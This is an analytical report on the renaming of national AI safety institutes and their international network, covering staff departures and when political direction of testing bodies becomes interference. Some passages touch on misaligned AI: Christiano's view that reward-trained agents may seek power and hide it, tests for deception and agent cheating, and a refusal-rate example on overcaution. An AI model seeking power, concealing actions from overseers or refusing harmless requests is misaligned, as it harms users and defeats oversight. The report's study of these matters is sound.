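South Korea has moved furthest in the other direction. Its institute, a division of the government research organisation ETRI, opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. The act, in force since 22 January 2026, gave the institute the legal basis that its American and British counterparts lack. Article 12 is headed "AI Safety Institute" in the version that the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) publishes, which includes amendments of January 2026. Peter Kyle could rename the British institute in a speech, but a Korean minister would need lawmakers to amend the act, or the new name would differ from the one in the law.

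The Korean institute has no more power over companies than the British one. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said in November 2026 that it supplies evidence for companies and the government to act on, but does not approve or stop releases. He also said that developers do not invite the institute to test a model just because it wants to, so it needs diplomacy and legislation to get access before release. So far it has tested models in the government's programme to build Korean foundation models, and helped check AI systems before the technology company Kakao and the National Assembly used them, according to *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, an interview for ZDNet Korea (김, 2026).

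Kim is widening the Korean institute's remit, whereas Kyle narrowed that of the British one. Kim wants the Korean institute to also investigate harm after AI is released. It plans to open a website, possibly in early 2027, where the public can report harm from AI, and it has recruited 80 volunteers to look out for errors and dangers. Kim also wants specialist testers for AI that gets teenagers addicted and for AI that helps people make dangerous chemicals.

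Canada's government changed its emphasis but kept the institute's name. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, said in a speech the following month that the government would focus less on warnings and regulation and more on making sure the economy benefited from AI. Kyle and J. D. Vance had said similar things that February. Yet the institute, which Solomon's predecessors had founded six months before he took office, continued to work on safety, and he is not publicly known to have ordered any change to its research. In July 2026 the institute published an argument for telling the public as much as possible about AI tests, weeks after officials had reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing its assessments.

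Australia took part in the international network for a year without an institute. When the members ran a joint test in 2025, four Australian organisations did the technical work, including the national science agency's data unit and a small security company, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. A week later it published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws and put aside earlier proposals for compulsory safeguards on high-risk AI. Ministers therefore adopted the word "safety" while becoming less interested in regulating for it, so an institute's name is a poor guide to a government's policy.

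France linked AI testing with security before Britain announced the same emphasis, which is some evidence against the idea that Washington started the trend. It created the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Kyle's speech, and the English version of the institute's name has never included "safety". This is partly a matter of translation, since the French word *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. But the French government also gave a leading role to the prime minister's office for defence and national security.

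The European AI Office is legally the hardest of these bodies to redirect. The AI Act allows the Commission, acting through the office, to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require companies to withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Removing any of these powers would require a new law, agreed by the European Parliament and the member states. However, the office is part of the Commission and has no independent board, so commissioners can still decide how many people it employs and how actively it uses its powers. The political mood that influenced other governments has affected them too, and in the week of Kyle's speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

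### A network for safety

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, governments agreed to build the network. Germany and Italy had signed the founding document and seemed likely to join, but the final place went to Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

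The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024, about two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The US institute became its first chair when the institute's future was already in doubt. In its mission statement, the network set out to build a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations" and listed research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its priorities (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Inclusion meant sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development.

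The network paid particular attention to AI-generated images, text and sound. Governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on the risks, such as fraud and sexual images of children, according to NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch. That total seems to count only the first of four yearly payments of $1.8 million from South Korea. The American share, $3.8 million for safe and responsible AI in developing countries, was to come from the foreign aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. It is unclear how much of the money reached researchers.

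American, British and Singaporean experts ran the first joint test before the launch. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on several languages, and on "closed-domain hallucinations", in which a model adds claims that are not in the text it was given. The exercise was mainly a test of their own methods. They found that small differences could affect the results, so two institutes might score the same model differently without either making a mistake.

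By July 2025 the network's members had finished a third exercise, this time on AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. At their meeting in Vancouver that month, the members released a research agenda on AI-generated content, which Australia and Canada had led. Four months earlier, NIST had removed labelling such content from its own consortium's research agreement. The Americans attended the meeting, but the network could continue work on the subject because other governments were willing to lead it.

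### How the network lost the word

The network's name also came up in Vancouver. Before the meeting, Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*, reported that the British and American institutes had changed their names since the previous winter, leading to speculation about the network's direction. Kim told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that the members discussed a new name but did not approve one because some of them objected.

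Only one outlet, the Korean trade publication THE AI, has named the countries on each side. Its article *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reports that the Americans proposed replacing "Safety" with "Standards" and the British proposed "Security", each following the new name of their own institute. Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name. The article places the Paris AI summit in May instead of February, which is a reason for some caution about its list of countries, but its overall account matches what Kim said.

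Oliver Ilott, then the director of the British institute, was chosen at the same meeting to take over as chair in November. The position had been empty since Elizabeth Kelly left the US institute in February, though the United States was still the chair country.

In early December, the US institute hosted the network's members in San Diego, and the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quotes a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The British institute became the network's coordinator.

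The new name looks like a compromise because it drops "safety", which the objectors wanted to keep, but doesn't replace it with "standards" or "security". Nobody has publicly explained why the objectors changed their minds, or whether all of them did. Kim, whose institute had reportedly been one of the objectors, said the network needed to realign its priorities with rapid advances in AI. He also confirmed that the network had changed its name after "UK-led calls" for the change, according to Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*.

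The network's stated purpose changed along with its name. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government's announcement of 9 December, gives the purpose as building shared approaches to "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI". British officials wrote as if this had been the purpose since 2024. The announcement doesn't mention the founders' aims of understanding risks and ways to reduce them, or help for less developed countries. Testing, one of the four original priorities, has become almost all of the network's job.

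### What the network does in 2026

The members published a first list of agreed principles in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight, most of them good laboratory habits. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. Kim makes the same point about Korean, so at least this part of the original interest in inclusion remains.

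The network's members could not agree on whether evaluations should use "risk models". A risk model is a theory of how what a test measures could lead to real-world harm. Suppose an AI system answers 70% of a set of difficult chemistry questions. A risk model would describe who might misuse the answers, which step of making a weapon currently stops them, and whether the system gets them past it. Without one, a minister who sees the 70% score cannot tell whether to worry. Some participants objected that evaluations do not always measure risk, which is true of a public mathematics benchmark. But the founders created the network to understand risks, and 15 months later its members were unsure whether their tests needed to be about risk.

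In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first full guide to good practice. The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers the choice of benchmarks, ways to make results comparable, record-keeping, and capability elicitation, which means adjusting instructions and tools until a model performs as well as it can. A tester who stops adjusting too early will underestimate what a dangerous model can do.

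Three members wrote separate papers on questions left open in February:

- **Canada** argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold details that could help someone make a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.
- **France** advised evaluators with little money to work out first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.
- **Singapore** considered how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and data around the model.

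The French advice comes close to arguing for risk models, and the Canadians assumed that some tests concern dangerous abilities. So people who do the testing still think about risk, even if the network no longer describes itself in those terms. The network plans more guidance, particularly on AI agents. It announced no further joint test in its February or July statement, so its public work has shifted from testing models together towards writing down how to test them.

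### Why the network changed and most institutes did not

American pressure is the most obvious explanation for the renaming but has the least evidence. No published document shows the Trump administration asking another government to drop "safety", or threatening to leave if the network kept the word. The administration certainly wanted to use the network for its own ends. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the aims of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence". But NIST published this two months after the renaming, and it describes only America's own aims.

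Even without open pressure, the other members may have dropped the word "safety" from the network's name to keep the United States in it. The administration had left other international bodies, including the World Health Organization, and a network for AI testing would lose much of its value without the country where most of the leading developers are based. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts continued US membership among the administration's AI safety measures, which suggests that some observers did not take it for granted. This explanation remains a guess about motives. It also does not easily explain why Japan and South Korea kept the word in the names of their national institutes, since both countries depend on the United States for their defence and would have had good reason to drop it if Washington had cared much about it.

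There is better evidence for imitation. Kim, an official who was present, connected the proposal in Vancouver with the British and American name changes, and later said that Britain led the calls for a new name. There was also a practical reason to change it, since after June 2025 the network's two most prominent members were no longer called safety institutes. It is harder to say whether Britain had itself imitated Washington. Axios (2025) mentioned the British plan alongside Vance's remark in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Tech Brew (2025) suggested that a similar attitude was in fashion outside Washington, "whether because of the Trump administration’s cues or not", and noted that new wording on the British institute's website matched themes in Vance's speech. The similar wording is evidence of a shared mood, but it does not show that anyone asked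 Britain to adopt it.

Domestic growth policy is well documented in Britain, in Solomon's speech and in Australia's national plan. AI minister Kanishka Narayan justified the renamed network on the grounds that trust was "the foundation of progress", and British officials wrote that public trust was vital to AI adoption. Yet a government can pursue growth without dropping the word "safety". When the Korean institute opened, Kim promised that it would help Korean companies reduce risks that "hinder their global competitiveness", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. The institute's legal basis is a law that also funds research, data infrastructure and help for start-ups, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

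*完全性を期すための更新* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, includes a statement by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, that makes a similar connection. He called safety and security a vital priority, tied AI safety in developing countries to inclusion, and asked for fair access to computing power. Growth explains why ministers everywhere talk about adoption, but ministers in South Korea and India paired growth with "safety", the word that Britain and the United States abandoned.

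The official explanation for the focus on measurement is technical, and some of it predates the political changes. In 2024, before the network's new name and the change of American president, the testers found that small differences in method could change their results. They needed common methods before anyone could rely on their findings, and the 2026 guides are a sensible response. The network's founders had already called its members "technical organisations", so it did not give up making policy to concentrate on science.

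But the network could have improved measurement under its old name, and the need for better measurement does not explain why the announcement left out ways to reduce risk. The timing also fits a political explanation better than a technical one. THE AI reported that the first proposals in Vancouver used the British and American institutes' own new words, and that "measurement" came up only after other members had refused those. Most likely, Britain and the United States wanted to drop "safety" for their own reasons, and the technical case then gave the other members a replacement they could accept. The members have not published minutes from Vancouver or San Diego, which would confirm or refute this.

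## How have researchers, staff and former staff responded?

Most people who have criticised the US institute's redirection under their own names never worked there. Its best-known former leaders moved to a think tank and an AI company without describing their departures as protests. At least one prominent scientist stayed through the change of president. OpenAI asked the government to increase the institute's funding.

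In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or object in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Loyalty, his third term, is the attachment that holds people back from leaving. In a government office, loyal staff often stay and adapt to new orders.

### Who objected

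The reported plan of February 2025 to dismiss up to 500 NIST employees drew a quick response. Within a day, Meyer had statements from the heads of three advocacy groups:

- Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that closing the institute would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive, because it coordinated work that the whole industry needed.
- Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the country would lose its means of spotting when AI might contribute to nuclear or biological risks, in return for savings he called trivial.
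- Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cutting costs at NIST "a gift to China".

All three used arguments that a Republican Commerce Secretary might accept, which was sensible if they wanted to save the institute. In the statements Meyer printed, they talked about competitiveness and national security, and none of them defended NIST's work on fairness or misinformation, the subjects most at risk.

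Only Green-Lowe made a specific request. He wanted Howard Lutnick, whom the Senate had confirmed the day before, to learn about his department's AI work and explain publicly how he would protect it from broad budget cuts. Green-Lowe had some reason for hope, because Lutnick had told senators that he wanted light-touch AI standards, modelled on those for cybersecurity, that the rest of the world would follow. Lutnick kept the institute when he renamed it in June. But he had already praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing, weeks before the three groups spoke up, so they may not have influenced his decision.

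The new March 2025 research agreement directly affected the consortium's outside researchers. Stella Biderman of Eleuther attributed the new wording to the White House on the record, but her remark did not establish how it would affect anyone's research. A month later, Whitford reported that the campaign against ideological bias was raising questions about how AI would be studied at NIST, which had long guarded its apolitical reputation. That reputation may discourage NIST scientists from arguing publicly, because criticizing a president's policy can look partisan even when the complaint is about measurement.

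NIST is not known to have restored any of the deleted terms in response. A 2026 NIST rule requires consortium members to clear outside articles about the consortium, which has made it harder for them to object in print.

The July 2025 instruction to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework drew sharper criticism. *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, presents the instruction and the new purchasing rules as an update of Trump's first-term complaint that social media platforms silenced conservatives. He had threatened then to regulate the platforms strongly or close them down. The commentary likens the new policy to the top-down censorship that Trump said he was fighting. This is a fair criticism of the purchasing rules, which reward companies for changing their models' output. It is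 weaker against the change to the framework, because companies may ignore NIST's advice. There is no evidence that the criticism has delayed a revision.

By autumn 2026, outside researchers were asking what government testers were for. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quotes Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, who saw an "unclear mission" for government evaluators if the administration also encouraged the largest companies to test themselves or hire private firms. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had been promoting such firms, though a company can limit their access or stop using them.

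A public institute does not need the companies' fees, so it is freer to annoy them, but it relies on them to give it access voluntarily. If it has to keep them happy, and its superiors decide what it publishes, it may not look much more independent than a hired firm. This is probably why Koepke's question is hard for the government to answer.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the same reporter that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older tests check only the result. An agent asked to book a flight, for example, passes if the booking exists. But the agent could have made a serious mistake along the way, which the tester would find only by reading every step it took. The institute's staff already search the transcripts of agent tests for cheating, so Kapoor was describing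 a shortage of the work they do, not criticizing the institute's scientists.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center made the most general complaint, that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute, and instead pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

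### Who spoke anonymously

The two former officials who told the Associated Press about the institute's informal line to the White House withheld their names, even though they had left, to protect colleagues who still worked there. In a very small office, an official who reads a leaked detail can often guess who knew it.

The story does not say whether the two had worked at the institute or what they thought of the arrangement. They may have been officials elsewhere in government.

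NIST staff also complained anonymously under Biden, reportedly threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Such a threat combines exit and voice, since the objectors hope they will not have to carry it out. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that if NIST's "superstar scientists" were going to quit, he hoped Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo would look at what she stood to lose and reconsider. She appointed Christiano anyway. An anonymous threat is easy to dismiss because the minister cannot tell how many people are behind it or whether any of them would be hard to replace.

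The staff who defended Allen Astin in 1953 made their threat openly and in large numbers. No comparable statement from serving staff of the US institute has come to light since January 2025. Elected politicians have objected more, and in the summer of 2026 members of Congress from both parties questioned the halt in publication.

### Where the former leaders went

Several people who shaped NIST's work on AI have taken jobs elsewhere since the start of 2025. The table includes Christiano, who took on a second role while keeping his first.

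| Person | Role at NIST | Next known role | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurie Locascio | Director of NIST | Head of the American National Standards Institute, early 2025 | None reported |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief AI advisor; lead author of the AI Risk Management Framework | Head of the AI initiative at Brookings, from 10 March 2025 | To combine technical expertise with policy research |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the institute | Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic | None reported |
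| Reva Schwartz | Principal investigator for AI bias | Evaluation work through Civitaas Insights, by March 2026 | None known |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, then senior technical advisor | Board of the OpenAI Foundation, September 2026 | To reduce the risk of losing control of AI |

Tabassi had been a civil servant for more than 25 years, under presidents of both parties, when Brookings (2025) announced her appointment on 30 January, ten days after Trump's inauguration. The reported cuts, the new research agreement and the White House order to change the framework she had written all came later, the order by almost six months, so none of them can have caused her departure. Employers rarely fill such senior posts in ten days, and she had probably been discussing the job before Trump took office. In the announcement she said she was excited to combine her technical expertise with "strategic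 foresight", and she did not mention the administration.

Kelly announced her departure a few days later. In her LinkedIn post, which Meyer quotes, she wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill, and that she looked forward to its work in the years ahead. People are usually polite when they leave, so the post is weak evidence of her opinion of the new government. But it gave the institute's defenders a useful line two weeks later, when the cuts were in the news.

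Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's former director, now works for Anthropic. Her job there is to make AI benefit humanity, according to *Elizabeth Kelly*, a biographical page from the conference organiser Concordia. Insurance Journal reports that as director she oversaw the agreements that gave the institute early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nothing suggests that she favoured Anthropic while in office, but people who wonder whether the institute's officials are lenient with their future employers can point to her move, just as the White House could point to Collin Burns's past.

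Appel's *NIST framework might help organizations prepare for AI regulations* identifies Schwartz as NIST's principal investigator for AI bias and quotes her saying that the new framework was "not a checklist". NIST removed "AI fairness" from its partners' agreement in March 2025. A year later, when she gave the interview *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), Schwartz had left NIST and was continuing her work elsewhere, developing ways to find out how AI changes culture and society in practice, including effects that ordinary technical tests miss. When and why she left is not publicly documented, so her departure does not establish that NIST purged fairness research.

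Tabassi and Schwartz are two of the eight authors NIST lists for the framework's July 2024 companion on generative AI. Whatever the reasons for the departures, NIST will have to revise the framework without its lead author if it carries out the White House's instruction. Whoever revises it can easily delete a reference to misinformation, but may not know which other parts of the text depended on it.

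Other departures from the founding team by 2026 would be weak evidence of how staff responded, because a good deal of that turnover would be ordinary. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* lists the team that Raimondo completed in April 2024. It included Adam Russell from the University of Southern California and Rob Reich from Stanford, and academics commonly take government posts for a year or two before returning. Mara Quintero Campbell and Mark Latonero came from other jobs in the Biden administration.

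### Paul Christiano's two roles

Christiano outlasted Kelly and both directors who followed in 2026. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Accounts differ on whether he had left the government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he "served" as an adviser to the institute. But the OpenAI Foundation wrote that he "is" a senior tech advisor there, and added in a footnote that he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He would not need to recuse himself if he had already resigned, so he had most likely kept the post.

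Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI companies may soon automate their own research, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years. AI systems would then help build better ones, and this feedback could quickly produce superintelligence. Companies also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He believes recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical worry. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

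He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI because he thought the company could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

Christiano wrote in his statement that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, which a company cannot provide by itself. He did not mention the institute. He kept both positions and did not write that he now expects to achieve more on a company's board than in a government testing office, although one could infer this.

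His new role was still a loss for the institute, which had so few experts that his recusal was close to a departure. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he had worked there on evaluating frontier models, including their abilities that matter for national security. After the recusal he could advise on other subjects but could not take part in any evaluation, even of a Chinese model.

The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the treatment of Burns five months earlier. The White House reportedly made Burns resign because he had worked for Anthropic, yet Christiano could apparently remain a government adviser while sitting on the board of OpenAI's parent charity. An adviser can stay out of all model evaluations and the director of a testing institute can't, but the contrast still makes it more likely that the objection to Burns was about Anthropic itself as well as conflicts of interest.

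### Staying, adapting and asking for more

Christiano's decision to stay is the best documented among the institute's scientists. In *Paul Christiano*, his profile page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he introduces himself as a technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Lutnick's new name for the institute. He therefore kept working there after Lutnick left human control of AI out of its mission, although he considers losing that control the greatest danger. He had reason to be patient, because the institute kept testing frontier models and addressed control again in its October 2026 guidance.

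Other staff also appear to be adapting, judging by the institute's publications. Its scientists write about "SI" instead of AI and control incidents instead of safety, but they study much the same problems. Readers can't tell from these documents whether the scientists thought the new terms silly, harmless or better than the old ones. Even less is known about the views of the three senior officials whom, according to CNA, the White House planned to bring under its own advisers in October. Nobody has published their names or said publicly whether they wanted to go.

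Outside government, Carson went from protest to support in less than four months, though he wanted a well-funded institute both times. In February he called the cuts a gift to China, and in June he praised the renamed institute for looking at the risks of both American and foreign models. His group also claimed that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI had begun under Trump's first administration (Americans for Responsible Innovation). That is exaggerated. NIST was working on AI then, and Tabassi had set up its AI Innovation Lab in 2018, but the programme for testing the most advanced models dates from 2023. The claim makes more sense as an attempt to get Trump to treat the institute as his own.

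By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press. The company stands to gain, because a respected government tester can reassure customers with little downside for OpenAI, and it can't block a release as long as testing is voluntary. The request was still reasonable, and it suggests that OpenAI doesn't find the institute's tests of its models a burden. By November the institute's allocation was still $10 million, and it had less expertise for evaluations than when OpenAI made the request, because OpenAI's own Foundation had recruited Christiano.

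In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. NDTV pointed out that the institute's core tasks already included setting technical standards and evaluating AI systems. A body that could punish its members would have more authority than the institute has ever had. But it would answer first to the industry, and companies might start giving it the models and engineers' time that they now give the government. The new body could also help the institute by relying on its tests, as a private inspector relies on public standards.

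### Comparisons with other civil servants

The political scientists Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied personnel records covering millions of US federal employees between 1988 and 2011. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), they found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after presidential elections, particularly at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. They also found some evidence that officials one level down stayed longer when posts above them fell vacant, apparently hoping for promotion.

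Tabassi, a senior career official who left in the first weeks of a new presidency, fits the first pattern. But the pattern cannot explain her decision. Some senior people leave after every election, including people who voted for the winner, and a higher departure rate does not show which of them would have stayed under a different president.

The comparison fits most of the institute's staff less well. In early 2025 the majority were still on probation, so they were not senior career officials and were not well protected against dismissal. They also had unusually good alternatives, because specialists in testing frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them, while a specialist in farm subsidies who dislikes a new government may have few other employers. Some would have left for the money under any president. Others may have stayed despite better offers, which suggests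 more commitment to the work than staying in a secure job without other offers.

Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) considers exit alongside two less visible responses, which are changes in how hard officials work and how much they invest in learning their subject. Both matter in AI testing, where a scientist might need a year to build a good test of whether a model can deceive its operators. If she suspects that her superiors will shelve the results, she could stay and do everything she is asked but never start on the test. The institute would then lose the test without any change in its staffing figures.

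The US institute is so small that a count of departures can't reliably show whether staff left in protest. If an office of 40 people normally loses four a year but loses seven after an election, the extra three may have left in protest, or two may have taken other jobs and one may have left to care for a new baby. Researchers can average out such coincidences across records of millions of employees, but not within one small office.

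Silence from staff is just as hard to interpret. Some probably approve of the present mission, because they came to test models for cyber and biological risks and still do. Others may disagree but keep quiet. The two former officials took precautions, which suggests that people close to the institute consider retaliation possible. An anonymous survey could distinguish the two groups if staff believed it was anonymous.

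## When is redirection democratic control, and when is it interference?

A government exercises democratic control when it openly chooses what a testing body studies, but it is usually interfering with science when it alters or withholds what the body found. Choosing who does the work can be either, depending on the reason. By that standard, the British decision to drop bias as a research topic was legitimate, and the American halt in publishing model evaluations probably was not. The main bill in Congress to protect the US institute would give it a basis in law but would not require it to publish its evaluations.

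### The case for political direction

An institute with $10 million a year can't test everything, so someone has to decide what it will leave out. Whether its next test should cover nerve agents, discrimination in hiring or Chinese propaganda depends on which harms people most want to avoid, and no experiment can settle that. Voters can remove a president who chooses badly, but not a laboratory director.

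Scientists also make value judgments when they define terms that sound technical. A tester who builds one meaning of "fairness" into a benchmark has favored it over others, perhaps without noticing.

"Safety" has the same problem. Suppose one chatbot helps with 2 of 100 dangerous requests and refuses 30 of 100 harmless ones, while another helps with 5 of the dangerous requests and refuses only 3 of the harmless ones. A tester who counts only the dangerous requests will call the first chatbot safer. Someone it refused to answer about their own medicine might disagree, and expertise in computer science does not make the tester's preference count for more than that person's.

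In "The Politicized Presidency" (1985), the political scientist Terry Moe explained why presidents rarely leave expert agencies alone. Voters hold presidents responsible for almost everything the government does, but presidents directly control little of it. They therefore want officials who respond to their wishes more than they want neutral experts. They can get such officials by appointing loyal people to the agencies, or they can move decisions into the White House. Moe thought the office creates this demand, whatever the president's character.

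If Moe is right, an agency that defies the president will probably lose its work to someone more compliant. The British institute accepted a new name and a narrower remit, and then got more money and direct access to the prime minister. The American institute also complied, yet Trump left it out of his June 2026 testing order, so compliance does not guarantee influence. But open defiance in early 2025, when the administration was planning deep cuts at NIST, could easily have ended the institute.

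### The case against it

People use an institute's measurements because they cannot make them themselves, so they have to trust the institute. Political control can quickly destroy the value of a test. Suppose half of all new models are safe enough to release, and an honest institute passes 90% of the safe ones and, by mistake, 10% of the unsafe ones. A model that passes then has a 90% chance of being safe.

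If officials turned half of the failures into passes, the institute would pass 95% of the safe models and 55% of the unsafe ones, so a model that passed would have only a 63% chance of being safe. Customers could not see which results the officials had changed, so they would have to trust the honest ones less too. Even a false suspicion of tampering would have some of this effect. The government could also no longer calm a worried public with a true result.

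Political pressure can damage trust in an institution's results even when it doesn't change them. When the White House removes a director because of a past employer, or NIST copies a phrase from a party platform into a research contract, outsiders cannot check whether the same pressure affected the results, and they may reasonably assume that it did.

Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, studied American departments between 1862 and 1928 in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). He found that a few, including the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture, earned enough trust to win considerable freedom from politicians. They built a reputation for work that nobody else could do, and many different groups valued that work, so politicians risked political damage if they overruled them.

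The Bureau of Standards had a strong reputation when Weeks tried to remove its director over the AD-X2 tests. It was more than 50 years old, and the military needed it. The US institute is three years old and has few ways to build a reputation other than publishing good work. An order to stop publishing therefore also makes it less able to resist later orders.

Moe's and Carpenter's arguments are more compatible than they might seem. A president wants control of a testing body partly because people believe its results, but if he uses that control too freely, people will stop believing them.

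The case for democratic control and the case against interference mostly concern different decisions, so neither refutes the other. Voters' preferences are relevant to whether an institute should study bias or bioweapons, but they cannot determine whether a model wrote a working cyberattack.

### A test with three levels

One way to separate control from interference is to ask what the politicians actually decided:

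- **Which questions the body studies.** This is normally legitimate if someone answerable to voters does it in the open.
- **Who studies them.** This is legitimate if the reason is ability, a conflict of interest or the usual change of leaders after an election. It is interference if officials remove someone because of a result, or to get a different one.
- **What happens to the findings.** Altering or withholding them is interference unless officials can give a specific reason, such as details that would help an attacker, and apply it equally to results they like and dislike.

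A minister could interfere by forbidding a question because he expects an embarrassing answer. Timing is a useful clue. If Kyle had dropped bias from his institute's work a week after it found that a favoured company's model discriminated against women, he would in effect have been suppressing that finding. Nothing on the public record suggests that this happened.

| Episode | Level | Judgement |
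|---|---|---|
| Removal of Allen Astin over the AD-X2 tests, 1953 | People | Interference. Weeks publicly gave the tests as a reason. |
| Dropping of bias from the British remit, February 2025 | Questions | Democratic control. Kyle announced the change and explained it to Parliament. |
| New research agreement for NIST's partners, March 2025 | Questions | Choosing new subjects was within the government's rights, but NIST did it without a public explanation. The facts are too thin to say who wrote the wording or whether it ended any research. |
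| Removal of Collin Burns, April 2026 | People | Too thin to judge. A conflict of interest would be a proper reason and a feud with his former employer would not, but no official has given a reason on the record. |
| Halt in published evaluations, June 2026 | Findings | Probably interference, because officials gave no public reason. The reports of the halt rest on unnamed sources, and nobody outside knows which finished evaluations it covered. |

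A defender of the White House could object to the last judgement by arguing that an evaluation is advice to the government, which officials may keep private just as they would a lawyer's memo. This is a good argument for an office that never publishes, but a weaker one for an institute whose evaluation of DeepSeek came out with a triumphant statement from the Commerce Secretary. If a government publishes the advice it likes, it cannot easily claim that the rest has to be confidential.

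Critics of the British decision could complain that the test is too lenient about which questions a minister can drop, because Kyle passes it even though he left nobody with both the job of testing new models for bias and the access to do it. But the test only determines whether the decision was his to make, and voters and members of Parliament can still think it was a bad one.

### A founding statute

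Neither institute has a founding statute. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has been trying to pass one for the US institute since at least 2024. That year he and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a bill for a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The bill passed the House science committee (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*) but never became law.

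MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in January 2026 Obernolte called it "unhealthy" for every administration to start "a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the institute should have a basis in statute, though he wanted it to focus on standards. The White House supported this while it was still redirecting the institute, so it presumably did not expect the law to stop it from doing so.

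Obernolte's current bill, H.R. 9363, suggests that this expectation was fair. He introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with three other Republicans and one Democrat, Valerie Foushee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The table is based on the 16 June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).

| Provision | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
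| NIST must have a Center for AI Security and Innovation, with duties fixed by law | Lutnick could not have removed those duties in a press release. |
| The Commerce Secretary appoints the director, with no fixed term | Little. The administration could still have removed Burns. |
| The director joins any White House interagency process on AI policy and may write directly to the National Security Council | The institute could have argued for a role in the June 2026 testing order. |
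| The director "may" publish evaluations | Little. Officials could still have pressed the director to stop. |
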